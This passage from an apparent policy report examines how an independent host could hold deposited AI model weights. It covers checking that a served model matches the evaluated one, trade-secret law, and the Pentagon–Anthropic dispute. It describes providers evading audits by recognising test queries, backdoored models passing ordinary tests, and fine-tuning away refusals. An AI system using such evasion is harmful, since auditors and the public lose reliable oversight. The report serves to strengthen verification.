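How much these differences matter depends on the research. If a probe finds where a model represents honesty, the finding may well hold for a compressed copy of the same weights. A study of how often the product helps with dangerous requests could be badly wrong if the host lacks the product's filters. Updates to the weights could invalidate both kinds of findings. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* uses a proof and experiments to argue that testing a model's answers cannot reliably show whether it will stay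 aligned after an update. The host would therefore need a new copy after each significant update, or at least a warning that its copy was out of date.

### What developers' documentation leaves out

Developers publish a lot about safety tests but little that links those tests to the deployed service. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the documentation of 13 providers, seven model developers and six hosts. None met all three of the paper's requirements, which were to identify the version evaluated, show through the API which version was answering, and explain which changes would trigger a new evaluation.

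The same paper describes four small experiments on live services. Behaviour differed between companies serving DeepSeek V3 and between languages within one service. Another experiment repeated fixed queries over 30 days to look for changes. Without a public link between the service and an evaluated version, outsiders could not tell what had caused the differences. A host with the right copy could test the possible causes one at a time.

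Abraham and Bucknall looked at a different sample of nine developers and seven hosting companies. Among the developers:

- All nine gave their models dated or numbered versions.
- Seven published safety measurements.
- Five documented how a customer could keep using one fixed version.
- Two published a central list linking their general model names to exact versions.
- None let an outsider trace an API answer back to the evaluation of the version that produced it.

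OpenAI scored highest with 23 points out of 37, and Meta lowest with 8. One person scored the developers from public documents, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores therefore measure what developers disclose, and some may keep much better records internally. A deposit agreement could require them to give those records to the host.

It would also have to permit the comparisons described below. Six of the nine developers had terms of service that restricted benchmarking, or restricted competitive uses in ways that could discourage outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for tests in the public interest. They also suggest requiring developers to disclose or re-evaluate any change that affects a model's capabilities, shifts its behaviour or replaces an important component. Developers could be required to update their deposits after the same kinds of change.

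### Publishing a commitment to the weights

The easiest remedy is for the developer to publish the hash of every weight file on the day it goes into service. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. At one gigabyte a second, a computer can hash a 2-terabyte model in a little over half an hour. The host would compare the deposit with the published hashes, so the developer could not later prepare a better-behaved copy for researchers.

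This assumes that the developer serves the file it has listed. Outsiders cannot check this, but a false entry would be risky for the company because a court or a whistleblower could compare the entry with the files on the servers.

Compression complicates the method because a model stored at 8 bits per weight has a different hash from its 16-bit original. The developer could publish both hashes and give the host the conversion program so that the host could repeat the conversion. That works only if the program produces exactly the same file every time, a requirement that Huawei's builds failed to meet.

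A commitment also covers only what the developer includes. If the developer lists the weights but omits the filters and hidden instructions, the host could have a perfect match and still lack part of the product, much as Banbury lacked part of the source code. A company that does not want competitors to see how often it changes its models could send the list to the host in confidence and publish a hash of it, so that nobody can rewrite the list later.

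### Attestation from the developer's servers

Attestation could replace the developer's assurance that the deposited model is the deployed one. The processors that serve the public would sign a hash of the weights they had loaded, and the host would compare it with a hash of the deposited weights.

Attestation protects the developer from the host elsewhere in a deposit, but when it is used to check which model is deployed, it has to protect outsiders from the developer, who owns the servers and can open them. The SL5 draft notes that chip makers do not promise that their protection will withstand this kind of physical access. A developer that only wants to cut costs is unlikely to attack its own processors, so attestation is better evidence against the quiet substitution of another model than against determined fraud.

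Each answer would also need a signature from the machine that produced it. Otherwise the developer could show auditors a machine running the deposited model and answer customers from a different one. The signature has to cover the filters and the router too, because a router outside it could send some questions to a cheaper model.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues consider trusted execution environments promising and expect them to slow a service less than cryptographic proofs would. The main obstacle is getting providers to adopt them. For full coverage, a developer would have to run its whole public service on suitable hardware, which costs far more than publishing a hash.

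An attestation identifies a program by the hash of its binary, which doesn't reveal what the program does. As at Banbury, inspectors who have read the source code still need a repeatable build to show that the code produces that binary.

### Comparing answers

Outsiders can also compare the public service with a trusted copy by giving both the same prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) introduces a test that needs no help from the provider. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even the same model gives different answers to the same prompt, and the test has to compare the overall pattern of answers. The main simulations used 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, with about ten continuations of each.

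The method lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token. It then calculates

D = A + B − 2C

where A is the average number of matches between two answers from the trusted copy, B is the average between two from the service, and C is the average between one from each. If both sources are the same model, the three averages should be equal and D should be close to zero. If the service has changed, its answers tend to match each other better than they match the trusted copy's, and D rises. Gao and colleagues also calculated D many times for pairs of samples that both came from the trusted copy. They flagged a service only if its D was larger than 95% of these.

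With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a range of changes, including compression and watermarks. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after a short training run on unrelated computer code. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Gao and colleagues then tested commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the 31 services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than $1.

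A flag does not prove that a company is cheating, since an error in the software that picks each token can also cause one. But some services' outputs differed more from those of Meta's weights than a completely different model's would have.

Cai and colleagues had less success detecting a provider that secretly substitutes a compressed model to save money. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers to tell compressed models from the originals, but accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name did not work well either. Models usually named their family correctly but not their size or compression, and a hidden instruction could make one give its name as Llama.

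They also tried Gao's test on 8-bit versions of Llama. It caught the compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, the false-alarm rate. Gao's higher median also includes cruder changes, such as 4-bit compression, which may explain part of the gap. The test worked better on larger models, except when the provider mixed compressed and genuine answers.

Token probabilities would make substitution easier to detect, because they contain much more information than the chosen words. But after Carlini and colleagues' attack on OpenAI's weights, several companies restricted what their APIs return. Such protections against theft can make a service harder to audit. In March 2025 OpenAI returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens, and Anthropic returned none.

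*API-TAIL (2026)*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses partial substitution using text alone. The tester runs each answer through the claimed model and measures how improbable its words are under that model. An honest provider's unusual settings may make the whole batch of answers more or less probable, so the method first adjusts for this shift. It then counts the answers whose improbability is still more than three standard deviations above the model's normal level. A substitute tends to produce a few of these outliers, and the tester flags the service if there are more than honest settings would explain.

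The test used 200 requests and cost less than $0.16. Across 26 services believed to be honest, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute gave 10% of the answers, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. An adapted version of Gao's test, adjusted for the same range of honest settings, never detected the substitute in the cases where the paper compared the two tests.

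Under ordinary user settings, API-TAIL never detected an earlier release of the same model when that release handled 10% of traffic, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. This was its one serious failure, and it is worrying because an earlier release is an obvious choice for a developer short of processors. The method is also designed to tolerate default instructions, so it is unsuitable for finding hidden ones.

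### A provider that recognises the test

Suppose a developer sends 5% of its traffic to another model, and a tester can recognise half of that model's answers without ever misjudging a genuine one. Each query then has a 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% chance of exposing the substitution. The chance that n queries all miss it is 0.975^n, so the tester needs about 119 queries for a 95% chance of detecting it.

Real tests sometimes misjudge genuine answers. If that happens 1% of the time, an honest developer would produce about one suspicious answer in 119 queries, so a single one doesn't prove substitution. The tester has to count the suspicious answers instead, and would need about 400 queries, which is still inexpensive, to catch the substitution 95% of the time while wrongly accusing an honest developer about 5% of the time.

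The calculation fails if the developer can tell which queries are tests. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known benchmarks and sends the matches to the genuine model. A developer could also watch for the host's account or network address. The next table again assumes no false alarms.

| Test queries the developer recognises | Chance that one query exposes the substitution | Queries for a 95% chance |
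|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 119 |
| 50% | 1.25% | 239 |
| 90% | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| 99% | 0.025% | 11,982 |
| All | 0 | No number is enough |

In the last case, the tester could send a million queries and get a million genuine answers while other customers still got the substitute 5% of the time. *Trust from afar* also concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out a provider that switches models during an audit. Varied questions help against a crude provider. In experiments on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a system that switched models to pass one kind of test failed as soon as a tester mixed several kinds. A model with a hidden backdoor passed all the ordinary tests but failed after one query designed around the backdoor's trigger, though a real tester might not know the trigger.

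A host could keep the developer from recognising its tests by using conversations that were never meant as tests. Volunteers would use the product as usual and later donate some of their prompts and answers. The host would then score these against its own copy with a method like API-TAIL. The developer could not have treated these queries differently unless it knew who would donate. Privacy concerns would limit what people shared. The host would also need the complete conversation, including any documents the model had read, and the hidden instructions could still distort the scores.

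### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Trust from afar* proposes attaching one to each answer, to prove that the model behind a published commitment produced it. The developer keeps its weights secret, and the customer doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware. Recognising a test no longer helps a developer cheat, because a substitute model cannot produce a valid proof for the committed model.

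The main obstacle is that creating a proof takes far more computation than running the model. Cai and colleagues describe the extra burden for large language models as substantial. Proving every answer a leading model gives its customers does not look practical yet.

Spot checks would take less computation than proving every answer. The developer could sign a receipt for each answer, tying the answer to the question and the model version. Later the host would pick receipts at random from those that customers had kept and demand proofs for them. Since the developer has to answer before it knows which receipts the host will pick, it cannot use the genuine model only for the answers that will be checked. If 5% of the answers come from a substitute and every one of those fails its proof, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one.

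The host may not need the proofs, because it has the deposited model and could rerun the chosen questions. The receipt would have to record the hidden instructions and the random numbers used to pick each token. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, which can occasionally change a word, so the host would have to allow for small mismatches.

Neither version proves anything about a filter that blocks or rewrites the answer afterwards, unless the receipt also covers the filter. A proof ties an answer to the committed model but doesn't show that the host has that model, so the host still has to check the hash of its deposit against the commitment.

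### What the host's copy adds

Most of these comparisons need a trusted copy of the model, and for a closed model only the developer has one. Gao and colleagues could test the Llama services because Meta had published the weights. Outsiders can compare a closed model's answers today with last month's, which may reveal a change but cannot show which version, if either, the safety report describes.

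A deposited copy fills that gap, and the testing takes a host little computing. *API-TAIL* needed two to eight minutes on one processor to score 200 answers with models of about 30 billion weights. If the time grows in proportion to size, a trillion-weight model would need at most about five processor-hours. Only a few numbers have to leave the site, so the testing could meet a very strict limit on outgoing data, and nobody needs to see the model's internals. Even a site like RAND's, which would run only fixed software, could run the test if its builders included the scoring program.

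When a test finds a difference, the host can look for the cause. It can compress its copy, add the developer's hidden instructions or change the sampling settings, and see which version best matches the public model's answers. It should ask the developer for an explanation before publishing, since most mismatches will probably have innocent causes, as Huawei's did. But the host can only try changes it knows about, which is another reason to require dated copies of the filters and instructions with the weights.

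### Models that the public never sees

These checks cannot show which models a developer uses only internally. Those models produce no public answers to compare with a deposit, and a developer can leave a file off its list of commitments without anyone outside noticing.

The inspectors in Banbury had an advantage because they examined only products that British operators were using or had ordered, and the operators knew what they had bought. An AI company's internal model has no outside customer who could tell inspectors it exists.

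Even when the products are known, the choice of which to inspect can cause disputes. In 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to decide which products the centre analysed. A deposit agreement should therefore let the host choose among all the versions a developer has released. Finding out about unreleased versions would require access to the developer's staff and internal records.

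## Monsanto's data and Corteva's seeds: trade secrets in other people's hands

To give a host a faithful copy of its product, a developer would have to hand over weights, filters, hidden instructions and internal records, most of which it treats as trade secrets. US law lets a company share such secrets without losing legal protection for them, but that protection depends heavily on the promises made when it shares them. The most useful precedents are two disputes from agriculture, one between a pesticide maker and its regulator, and the other between a seed company and a rival that bought its deposited seeds.

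### What makes something a trade secret

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Nearly every state has a similar law. Specific instructions are easier to protect than general descriptions because a competitor can copy them directly (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*), and few kinds of information are more specific than a file of weights.

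Developers have little legal protection for model weights besides trade secret law. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright requires a human author, whereas a mathematical process produces the weights, and that patents cover only inventions specific enough to define in an application. Unlike a patent or copyright, a trade secret is lost once it is published. If a host leaked the weights to the public, the developer could sue whoever was responsible but would probably lose its main legal right in the model.

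Sharing a secret under a duty of confidence does not make it public. Companies routinely show secrets to suppliers, consultants and possible buyers who have agreed to keep them, and courts require reasonable precautions, not perfect ones. If a developer put a current model on an ordinary university supercomputer, where users can copy most files, a thief's lawyer could argue that the developer had not taken reasonable care. Encryption, a short access list and a limit on outbound data would help protect the model from intruders and strengthen the developer's case in court.

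The duty of confidentiality also has to last as long as the weights need protecting. Some US courts have treated a secret as unprotected once the confidentiality agreement covering it expired, so a five-year agreement is risky for weights that may still matter after that. The researcher's agreement has to prohibit reverse engineering, which is legal unless a contract forbids it. Without that term, a researcher who worked out a layer's weights from activations they were allowed to see might not break trade secret law.

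### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

Before companies can sell a pesticide in the United States, they have to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which involves submitting research on its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto, then a large maker of weedkillers, had spent more than $23.6 million on this research. A 1978 law let the EPA use one company's data to judge a later company's application, and let the public see health and safety findings. Monsanto sued, arguing that the law took its property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires.

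In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. The rules on submitted data had changed twice, so whether the government had taken Monsanto's trade secrets depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch.

| Data submitted | What the pesticide law provided | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
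| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise about secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not publish data marked as trade secrets, or use them for another applicant without consent | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for some data, then use by others for payment; health and safety findings open to the public | No |

For the oldest data, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act, a general criminal law against leaks by federal employees. The majority held that this law was not a promise to the companies that submitted data. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, and thought Monsanto could have expected the EPA not to publish the oldest data. For the newest data, Monsanto knew the terms in advance and chose to accept them in return for permission to sell its products. The government had given an explicit guarantee and then gone back on it only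 for data submitted between 1972 and 1978.

Even for those years, Monsanto could not stop the EPA, because the amendment entitles an owner only to compensation. The 1978 law sent disputes about payment between companies to arbitration, and if an award fell short, Monsanto could claim the rest from the government in court.

### Voluntary and compulsory deposits

The Fifth Amendment restrains only governments, so if the weights leaked from a private university, the developer would sue for breach of contract or misuse of a trade secret. With a government host, the developer would want a written promise of secrecy before handing anything over, as Monsanto had from 1972 to 1978. If a later administration then opened the deposit to competitors, the developer could demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment. If the promise was made only in a contract, a court might treat the dispute as a contract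 claim instead. In both cases the likely remedy is money, which cannot make the weights secret again.

Suppose instead that Congress required developers to deposit a frontier model's weights before selling it, and stated that researchers could publish what they found. Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, a developer that went ahead would have accepted those terms, as Monsanto did after 1978. Musser reports that scholars disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Some think a developer has no claim if the government never promised confidentiality, while others argue that the government may not require a company to give up property in exchange for a licence.

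The Supreme Court has also narrowed the Monsanto precedent. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it ruled for raisin growers who had to turn over part of their crop to the government. Officials argued that the growers, like Monsanto, had accepted this as a condition of doing business. The Court replied that Monsanto had received a licence to sell dangerous chemicals, while selling raisins was no special benefit from the government. A compulsory deposit may therefore depend on whether judges think selling frontier models is closer to selling dangerous chemicals or to selling raisins. Recent evidence of models' hacking ability would help the government argue that they are dangerous, at least for the strongest models.

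A law covering models that developers had already trained would be harder to defend, because those developers could no longer decide whether to build them on those terms. But a developer that makes a confidential deposit keeps both the original weights and the secret. That is a much smaller intrusion than the Massachusetts law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. It is the only case Musser found in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. One judge in the majority thought publishing the formulas destroyed the property completely, which automatically made the law a taking. The other thought that rule applied only to land, but found that the law failed the usual test, which weighs the loss of value, the owner's expectations and the character of the government's action.

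The Massachusetts law offered no way to claim compensation, whereas the pesticide law did, and Musser advises legislators to provide one. For a deposit law, that would mean choosing an arbitrator and a method of valuation before anything leaked. The cost of training is easy to document but would understate the loss to a company whose whole business depended on the model. (Outright seizure or forced use of a model by the state raises different legal questions.)

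### xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013

The latest court decisions on compulsory AI disclosure concern information far less sensitive than weights. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI offered to the public in the state to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as its sources and whether it includes personal information. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law took its trade secrets without compensation.

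On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets, according to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *USA*, but found xAI's complaint too abstract to show that it would probably win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November, when one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. It had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

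xAI's loss in the first round is weak support for a government that wants to compel deposits. xAI lost because it had not identified a secret that the summary would reveal, and a developer ordered to hand over its weights could easily identify one. But AB 2013 requires publication to everyone, including competitors. Hattingh thinks disclosure to regulators alone might meet some of the public's need for information, and the same argument supports using a host that keeps the weights confidential.

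### Corteva v. Inari

Plant breeders often cannot describe a new variety in words well enough for others to reproduce it, so they place seeds with a depository when they apply for a patent. Corteva, one of the largest seed companies, deposited its seeds with the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a nonprofit. Inari, a younger company that edits plant genes, obtained Corteva's seeds from ATCC more than 200 times. It sent them to Belgium, according to IPKat's *US DOJ flags competition law concerns in Corteva v. Inari*. Corteva sued in September 2023, alleging that Inari had sequenced, grown and edited the seeds abroad to develop competing products.

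Inari had bought the seeds through a public system that Corteva also used to study thousands of competitors' samples, according to Inari's *Setting the Record Straight on the Corteva Litigation* (2026). But Inari had signed ATCC's contracts, called material transfer agreements, which banned commercial use without permission and allowed research only in the named investigator's laboratory. Inari argued that these restrictions had no force because patent rules require a deposit to be open to the public once the patent is granted.

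Judge Murphy rejected that argument on 21 August 2026 in *Corteva Agriscience LLC v. Inari Agriculture, Inc* (Murphy, 2026). He held that where a deposit is needed to explain an invention, the public may do whatever is needed to learn what the deposit discloses. He called this "reading" the sample, comparing it to reading the written part of a patent. Contract and patent law still apply to anything else a recipient does. The rule on public access contains nothing about transfer or commercial use, so ATCC could restrict both.

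Murphy did not decide whether Inari had gone beyond reading, which depends on the technology and the patent claim. Understanding one invention might require growing a plant, while understanding another might require sequencing its DNA (MLex, 2026). Murphy left the alleged breach of contract to a jury.

The trial was due to start on 23 September, and the companies settled three days into it, before the jury reached a verdict, according to Law360's *Seed Patent Fight Settles 3 Days Into Trial*. Inari agreed to destroy the seeds it had obtained from depositories and the material it had developed from them, and to transfer its intellectual property in edited versions of Corteva's genetically modified traits. The companies also plan to negotiate some licences. The other terms are confidential, according to Martin (2026), in *Seed Innovation Case Ends with Settlement*. Corteva recovered a lot,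 but only after three years of litigation, and outsiders cannot easily check that every seed has been destroyed.

Corteva deposited seeds to disclose its invention in exchange for a patent, which excludes competitors for a limited time. It could not choose who received them, and each recipient got seeds that could reproduce. A developer depositing model weights would instead aim to keep them secret. Approved researchers would take away only results, and the protection could last as long as the secrecy did. If the deposit followed patent-style rules and was open to anyone who asked, the developer would lose trade secret protection for whatever it revealed.

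Another part of the ruling is closer to a confidential deposit. Inari claimed that Corteva had put its plants into "public use" before applying for some patents, because independent farmers had grown them in field trials. Murphy ruled for Corteva because it had evidence that the farmers were bound to confidentiality, and Inari could not name anyone with unrestricted access. This was a patent question, but similar reasoning appears in trade secret cases. Outsiders can handle something valuable on their own premises without making it public, as long as they have agreed to keep it confidential.

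### How the law changes with the host

| Host | Law on leaks by staff | Public requests for records |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Trade Secrets Act, plus ordinary trade secret law | Federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) |
| National laboratory run by a contractor | Mainly ordinary trade secret law and contracts | FOIA, for records the agency controls |
| Public university | Ordinary trade secret law and contracts | State records law |
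| Private university | Ordinary trade secret law and contracts | Usually none |

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. Offenders face up to a year in prison, a fine and the loss of their job. Companies cannot sue under the act, but they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their information unlawfully. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, including Los Alamos, so people who work there are generally not federal employees and the act may not cover them. The general law against stealing trade secrets applies at every kind of host and carries a much longer maximum sentence. A jury convicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding under that law.

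Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but an exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from others. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper had requested data on how much individual shops received in food stamps. The Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Weights deposited with an agency under a written promise of confidentiality would almost certainly qualify.

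The exemption may not cover what the host produces itself. If government scientists find a weakness in a deposited model, the agency has not obtained that finding from the developer. A federal laboratory can reduce the risk of disclosure by signing a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work with companies. The law behind it lets the agency withhold certain commercially sensitive results for up to five years. Outsiders could still request the deposit contract, the list of approved projects or reports of security incidents, and the agency could remove only the protected parts. Researchers and the public would benefit from that openness, though the same documents might help someone plan a theft.

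Public universities are subject to state records laws, which vary. In Illinois, where the National Deep Inference Fabric has its machines, the law exempts trade secrets only if the business claimed confidentiality when it supplied them and disclosure would cause competitive harm. A developer would therefore need to label its files and documents on delivery, much as Monsanto had to mark its data in the 1970s. Northeastern, which leads the project, is private and generally outside such laws.

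A host in the European Union would work under the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, which each member state has put into national law. The directive defines a trade secret much as American law does, and it also permits people to reverse engineer something they lawfully hold, unless a valid duty forbids it. It gives more protection to people who speak out, covering those who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to serve the public interest, and those exercising freedom of expression. The closest American protection covers confidential reports to officials or a lawyer about suspected violations of law, along with sealed court filings. A researcher who discovered that a model was dangerous but broke no law would have a better, though still uncertain, defence in Europe.

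### What the contract has to settle

The host needs one agreement with the developer and another with each researcher. The developer would not sign the researchers' agreements but should be able to enforce them. Corteva had not signed ATCC's contracts with Inari either, and Murphy found a compelling basis for treating Corteva as a party those contracts were meant to protect. Naming the developer as such a party in each researcher's agreement would avoid a dispute over whether it qualifies.

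A fine-tuned model contains nearly everything in the original, just as an edited seed still contains the breeder's work. The developer should therefore own every modified version, and the researchers should own their code, data and findings. Otherwise the two sides could argue over ownership for years, as Corteva and Inari did before they ended their dispute by transferring rights.

**Permitted experiments.** A clause allowing "research use only" is too vague, since Corteva and Inari went to trial over similar wording. The contract could list the allowed methods, such as training probes, editing activations and fine-tuning, and ban attempts to reconstruct the weights. It should state whether a professor may use a finding in a start-up. The host should approve individual projects, because a developer that did so would learn what its critics were looking for and could reject their projects.

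It is easy to let researchers keep scores, charts and text, and to refuse them bulk activations. Probes are a harder case because a probe's length reveals the width of the layer it came from. Nobody can take back what researchers remember, and courts are wary of punishing people for what they remember. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI for the second time, finding that asking new employees about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A contract can forbid researchers to pass on named facts, such as the number of layers, but it should leave them free to use general skills and ideas in later work, including work on a competitor's model.

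**Liability.** No university could pay for the loss of a leading model. A state university may also be immune from damages claims in federal court, since the Supreme Court has upheld that immunity in patent and copyright cases and would probably do the same for trade secrets. The parties could cap the host's liability at the amount of its insurance, except for deliberate wrongdoing, and name the court that would hear a claim. The developer would carry the rest of the risk, which gives it a reason to inspect the site first. Researchers should not face financial ruin for an honest mistake, and the developer should promise not to sue them over experiments the host approved.

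Inari had to destroy derived material as well as the original seeds, and a host would have to delete fine-tuned versions, saved activations and backups as well as the original model. If the host stored these only in encrypted form, destroying the keys would make every copy useless, including any the staff had forgotten. Before deleting the model, the host should keep it long enough for others to check published findings, perhaps two years after the last paper.

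The developer will want a right to withdraw the model early, for example after a break-in. If that right is unconditional, the developer could use it to end a study that was going badly for the company. The contract could limit immediate withdrawal to listed security emergencies, confirmed by someone independent, and otherwise require enough notice for researchers to finish.

### Publication review and independence

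A developer has a fair reason to read papers before publication, since a diagram could accidentally reveal its model's architecture. But the trade secrets in *Monsanto* were largely tests of health and environmental effects. By the same logic, a developer could argue that evidence of a dangerous ability, or of an easy way to bypass a model's refusals, is confidential because competitors would profit from it. If a contract defined confidential information as anything whose release might harm the developer, the developer could suppress the findings that the deposit is meant to produce.

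The 1978 pesticide law suggests a better division. Congress opened health and safety findings to the public but generally kept manufacturing processes closed. A deposit contract could similarly list the weights, the architecture, the training methods and any internal documents the developer supplies as confidential, and state that findings about the model's behaviour, reliability and safety never are. The developer could ask for a listed item to be removed. It could not object that a conclusion was wrong or embarrassing, but it could publish a reply.

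Some safety findings would still need careful handling, because a prompt that defeats the safeguards of a model in public use could help criminals as soon as it is published. The contract could require researchers to report such a prompt to the developer and withhold its exact wording for a fixed period, while leaving them free to publish that the weakness exists.

Delaying a paper can do as much damage as censoring it. If a review takes 60 days and every revision restarts the clock, a paper revised three times waits eight months. By then the developer may have replaced the model. A first review of 30 days, after which silence counts as consent, would give the developer enough time to look for a short list of items. Later reviews could cover only the passages that had changed. A neutral referee with technical knowledge, paid from a fund that neither side controls, should settle disputes within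 a couple of weeks. The host's managers are a poor choice because they depend on developers for future deposits.

Interpretability papers would be the hardest to clear, since they normally report the layer where a feature appears and the size of its activations. Researchers could write that a feature lies about two-thirds of the way through the model and leave out the layer number. This would make the experiment harder to repeat from the paper alone, but the host could keep the exact settings for anyone it admits to check the work.

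## The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic and governments' power over a hosted copy

A contract can bind a host and its researchers, but a government may have the legal power to override it. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without the company's restrictions. No public record shows that the government carried out the threat. In June, though, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. A government could use either power on a deposited copy, and at some hosts it would not need to use either one.

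### The demand, the refusal and the ban

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and thought existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

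On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of Pentagon work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act. Using the Act would go much further than deleting two clauses from a contract. A senior official said the aim would be to force Anthropic to adapt the model itself, without any safeguards, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*.

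Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help in the meantime. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

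Agencies obeyed within days. NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. If an NNSA laboratory had been hosting a deposited Claude for outside researchers, their experiments would probably have stopped too, over a dispute unrelated to them. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

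The government never fully acted as if Claude were dangerous. On 4 March the Pentagon official leading the negotiations wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". By mid-April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two places because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and struck down one designation on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given the company no hearing beforehand, and had misused a law written for adversaries who sabotage military systems. She also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other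 treated it as essential to national security.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which rested on a broader law from 2018, by two votes to one on 25 September. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the person's motives do not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of terms the government disliked.

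Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The 2018 designation stands for now. Neither court decided whether the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to comply, because Hegseth had only threatened to use it.

### What a developer still controls after delivery

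The California case produced the best public evidence on this question. Pentagon officials had feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could do neither, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down that copy, or read the prompts. The Pentagon's version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The two restrictions at the centre of the dispute were therefore contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing or checking.

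The appeals court majority found that Anthropic has a different kind of control, because each new version behaves as Anthropic has trained it to and the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". A customer that wants up-to-date models has to keep returning to the developer, which gives the developer some influence over the customer's behavior.

A deposit would remove most of that influence, because researchers want one version that stays unchanged for years, which the Pentagon does not. The host would also have the equipment and staff to alter the model, since a deposit is meant to allow experiments such as fine-tuning away a model's refusals. The Pentagon's most extreme demand was that Anthropic do that work itself, and lawyers disagree about whether any law could compel it to. A government that controlled a research host could tell a few technicians to do it, and the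 developer might never find out.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could direct industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that two of its parts, Title I and Title VII, are relevant to AI.

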